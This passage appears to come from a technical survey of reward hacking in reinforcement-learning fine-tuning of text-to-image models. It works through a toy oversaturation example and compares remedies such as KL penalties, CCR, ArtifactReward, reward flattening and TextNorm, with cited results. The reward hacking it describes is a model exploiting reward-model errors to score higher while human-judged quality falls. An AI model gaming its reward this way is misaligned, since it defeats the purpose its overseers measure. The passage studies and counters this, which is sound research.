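In an invented example, the base model makes naturally coloured pictures 80% of the time and oversaturated ones 20% of the time, whatever the prompt. People rate the natural pictures 7 and the oversaturated ones 5, but the reward model gives the oversaturated ones one point more. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the optimum makes oversaturated pictures 40% of the time. The target score rises by 0.2 while the average human rating falls from 6.6 to 6.2. The usual checks on distance all look fine:

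- The KL divergence from the base model is 0.11. Always picking the better of two base images by a continuous score would give 0.19.
- The forward KL is 0.10. The model still makes plenty of both kinds of picture, so the diffusion loss hardly changes.
- If colour is the only difference, FID is about 5% of the value between an all-natural and an all-oversaturated set.
- Variety goes up. The chance that two pictures for a prompt differ in kind rises from 32% to 48%.

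An adapter would probably not prevent the shift either, since a general change in colour may need very few directions. With β = 4, the share of oversaturated pictures would rise only to 24%, but a deserved one-point lead would have just as little effect. A held-out reward model with the same bias towards saturated colour would favour the new model. A blind vote would favour the base model. If voters always notice the difference and each model's images are drawn independently, they prefer the base model in 32% of pairs and the new one in 12%.

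Such errors are common in real reward models. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, generated 50 images for each of 550 prompts with an unmodified Stable Diffusion 2.1. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt. Given one matching and one failed image for the same prompt, PickScore scored the matching one higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. ImageReward did so only 66% of the time on prompts that specified a number of objects.

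They also picked the highest-scoring of 16, 64 or 256 images from the base model. When the scores came from BLIP-2, an image-and-text network not trained on human preferences, the chosen images got worse as the number of candidates grew. The generator's weights never changed, so no restraint on training could have helped. However, the evidence for this decline is sample pictures, and the human labels mainly concern how well an image matches its prompt, not its beauty or realism.

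### A stronger penalty can lower quality

The choice of reference also matters. *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) compared several restraints on Z-Image, a recent text-to-image model. It tested DDRL and GARDO in the same training setup, but not at equal target scores. Each cell gives the target score, then DeQA, a learned score for image quality.

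| Restraint | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | Several rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default KL penalty | 0.938 / 3.24 | 0.842 / 3.71 | 0.377 / 4.05 | 1.456 / 3.87 |
| Larger KL penalty | 0.952 / 3.17 | 0.830 / 3.47 | 0.350 / 3.38 | 1.407 / 3.51 |
| DDRL | 0.923 / 3.64 | 0.814 / 3.77 | 0.330 / 3.41 | 1.384 / 3.74 |
| GARDO | 0.758 / 3.36 | 0.749 / 2.47 | 0.271 / 2.91 | 1.233 / 2.71 |
| CCR | 0.960 / 4.33 | 0.830 / 4.35 | 0.367 / 4.46 | 1.431 / 4.36 |

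The larger KL penalty lowered DeQA with every reward, probably because it pulled the model towards the base model without classifier-free guidance. The base model scores only 3.02 without guidance and 3.92 with it. DDRL's replay scored higher than the default KL penalty on DeQA with two of the rewards and lower with the other two, and its target score was lower with all four. GARDO's low target scores suggest that this version was not well tuned.

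CCR, the researchers' own method, preserves a direction rather than limiting a distance. It uses the frozen base model to calculate the direction in which guidance would push the new model's predicted image, then nudges the prediction that way. Without CCR, the change that GenEval training made to the predictions was at about 93.5 degrees to this direction, so it contained almost none of what guidance adds.

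CCR therefore teaches the model some of the effect of guidance, which explains part of its lead over the unguided alternatives. The quality scores are also poor at detecting visible defects, so higher values are not evidence of fewer extra limbs. On the 202 image pairs that Hong and colleagues used to test for such defects, DeQA scored the clean image higher 51% of the time, and MANIQA, another score in the comparison, did so 39% of the time.

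### A reward for the absence of defects

If the reward ranks pictures wrongly, the direct remedy is to correct it. Hong and colleagues first studied which errors training exploits. They trained two sizes of Janus-Pro for up to about 3,000 steps. The reward was HPSv2, an object detector, a language model that judges how well the picture matches the prompt, or HPSv2 and the detector together. HPSv2 led to vivid, over-saturated pictures, and the smaller model's run with it began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. The detector and the language model led to simple scenes built around the requested objects. Every reward also led to malformed objects and bodies, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

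Their remedy, ArtifactReward, asks an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is

p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no)),

where p(no) and p(yes) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. Nobody retrains its weights. Instead, an automatic procedure rewrites the question over several rounds, using cases that the previous wording got wrong, and keeps the wordings that best separate clean from defective images. About 200 labelled images were enough. ArtifactReward chose the clean image in 80% of the test pairs, against 68% for ImageReward, the best of the existing rewards.

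The table shows results for the larger Janus-Pro, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training reward | Match with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPSv2 and detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPSv2, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

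Training on HPSv2 alone made the pictures less realistic than the base model's, while adding ArtifactReward made them more realistic than the base model's. The aesthetic score fell, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. The result is encouraging, but one vision-language model supplied the reward and another judged the pictures, and the two may overlook the same defects. Training also requires running a seven-billion-weight model on every scored image, and the weights alone take up about 14 gigabytes of memory at 16-bit precision.

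### Flattening the reward

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, a paper at the 2026 CVPR conference, treats reward hacking as a relative of the adversarial example, a picture with a tiny change that fools a classifier. A score that depends on such tiny changes is fragile, so the method trains on the lowest score in a small neighbourhood of the image:

r̃(x, c) = min r(x + δ, c), over all changes δ of size less than ρ.

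The method approximates the minimum because finding it exactly would take too long. It takes one step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the reward fastest and uses the score there. It does the same with the generator's weights, then computes the update from both disturbed versions. The reward model stays unchanged. The second disturbance needs its own pass through generation and the gradient, so an update takes roughly twice as much computation.

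To support the idea, the researchers tracked one training run of Stable Diffusion 1.5. PickScore and ImageReward were lower when the target reward fell more sharply near the generated images (correlations of −0.80 and −0.67). These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that drift steadily during one run will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other.

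The training results are better evidence. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, flattening raised ReFL's score on HPSv2.1, the target, from 31.08 to 31.67 and its held-out ImageReward score from 0.536 to 0.671. For AlignProp, it raised the target score from 25.12 to 29.59 and ImageReward from −0.033 to 0.268. Both scores rose with each method, so slower training can't explain the benefit. Some of the figures need checking, because the same paper gives one combination an ImageReward score of 1.452 in one table and 0.903 in another. When 17 people compared images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, they preferred the look of the flattened versions in 57% to 65% of comparisons, but the researchers consider that study too small for firm conclusions.

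Flattening did not always keep the model closer to the base model. The FID between the two models' images fell from 76 to 49 for ReFL but rose from 89 to 93 for DRTune, another gradient method. Held-out scores improved for both, so quality can improve even when the model moves further from the base model.

The method should work best against faint texture, where a small change to the image removes the unearned score. It probably does little when the reward model gives higher scores to vivid colour in general, because an oversaturated picture is still oversaturated after a small change and keeps its higher score.

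### Asking about the wrong prompts too

TextNorm, the remedy that Kim and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares the score for the real prompt with scores for similar but wrong ones. For "two dogs", the alternatives might include "three dogs" and "three cats". A language model writes them when the prompt is too complex for simple rules. With r₀ as the score for the real prompt and rᵢ as the scores for the others, the new reward is

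exp(r₀/τ) / [exp(r₀/τ) + Σ exp(rᵢ/τ)],

where τ controls how much a small lead counts. If vivid colour adds the same bonus b to the picture's score under every prompt, each term is multiplied by exp(b/τ), and the bonus cancels. TextNorm could therefore remove the error in the saturation example, which flattening would leave in place. But a bonus for real beauty cancels in the same way.

The human votes are consistent with this. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 30 prompts. With reward-weighted training, TextNorm won comparisons on matching the prompt about twice as often as it lost, at similar image quality. With reinforcement learning, its lead on matching the prompt was larger, but image quality was worse. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because they tuned TextNorm on labels that were mostly about the prompt.

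Much of TextNorm's accuracy comes from using two reward models. On the 550 prompts, PickScore's accuracy rose from 76% to 78% with well-chosen alternative prompts, and to 82% when ImageReward was added with a penalty for disagreement between the two models. Random alternative prompts lowered PickScore's accuracy to 64%. The researchers also used this benchmark to choose TextNorm's settings, so the figures are somewhat inflated.

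Clark and colleagues tried switching off random parts of the reward model, without success. This method cannot replace these remedies, because it does not give the aesthetic predictor the visual detail or the prompt it lacks. Unlike flattening, it also does not search for the nearby change that lowers the score most.

### Which combinations have been tested

| Remedy | Together with an adapter | Together with replay |
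|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | No reported test | No reported test |
| Flattened reward | Yes, at rank 4 or 64 | No reported test |
| TextNorm | Yes, with a KL penalty as well | No reported test |
| Switching off parts of the reward | Yes, and it failed | No reported test |

Every run had an adapter, including those marked "yes" in the table, so the experiments don't show how much the adapter contributed. The closest test of combining a better reward with replay is still Zhang and colleagues' 2024 run, which added object detection and skin-tone balance to ImageReward. Janus-Pro has no diffusion loss, so replay would have to use the model's original loss for predicting the next image token.

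A corrected reward and replay could work against each other. If the new reward penalises vivid colour but the replayed pairs come from a filter that favours it, the replay loss will keep restoring the colour that the reward loss removes. Scoring the replay images with the corrected reward before training would reveal the conflict.
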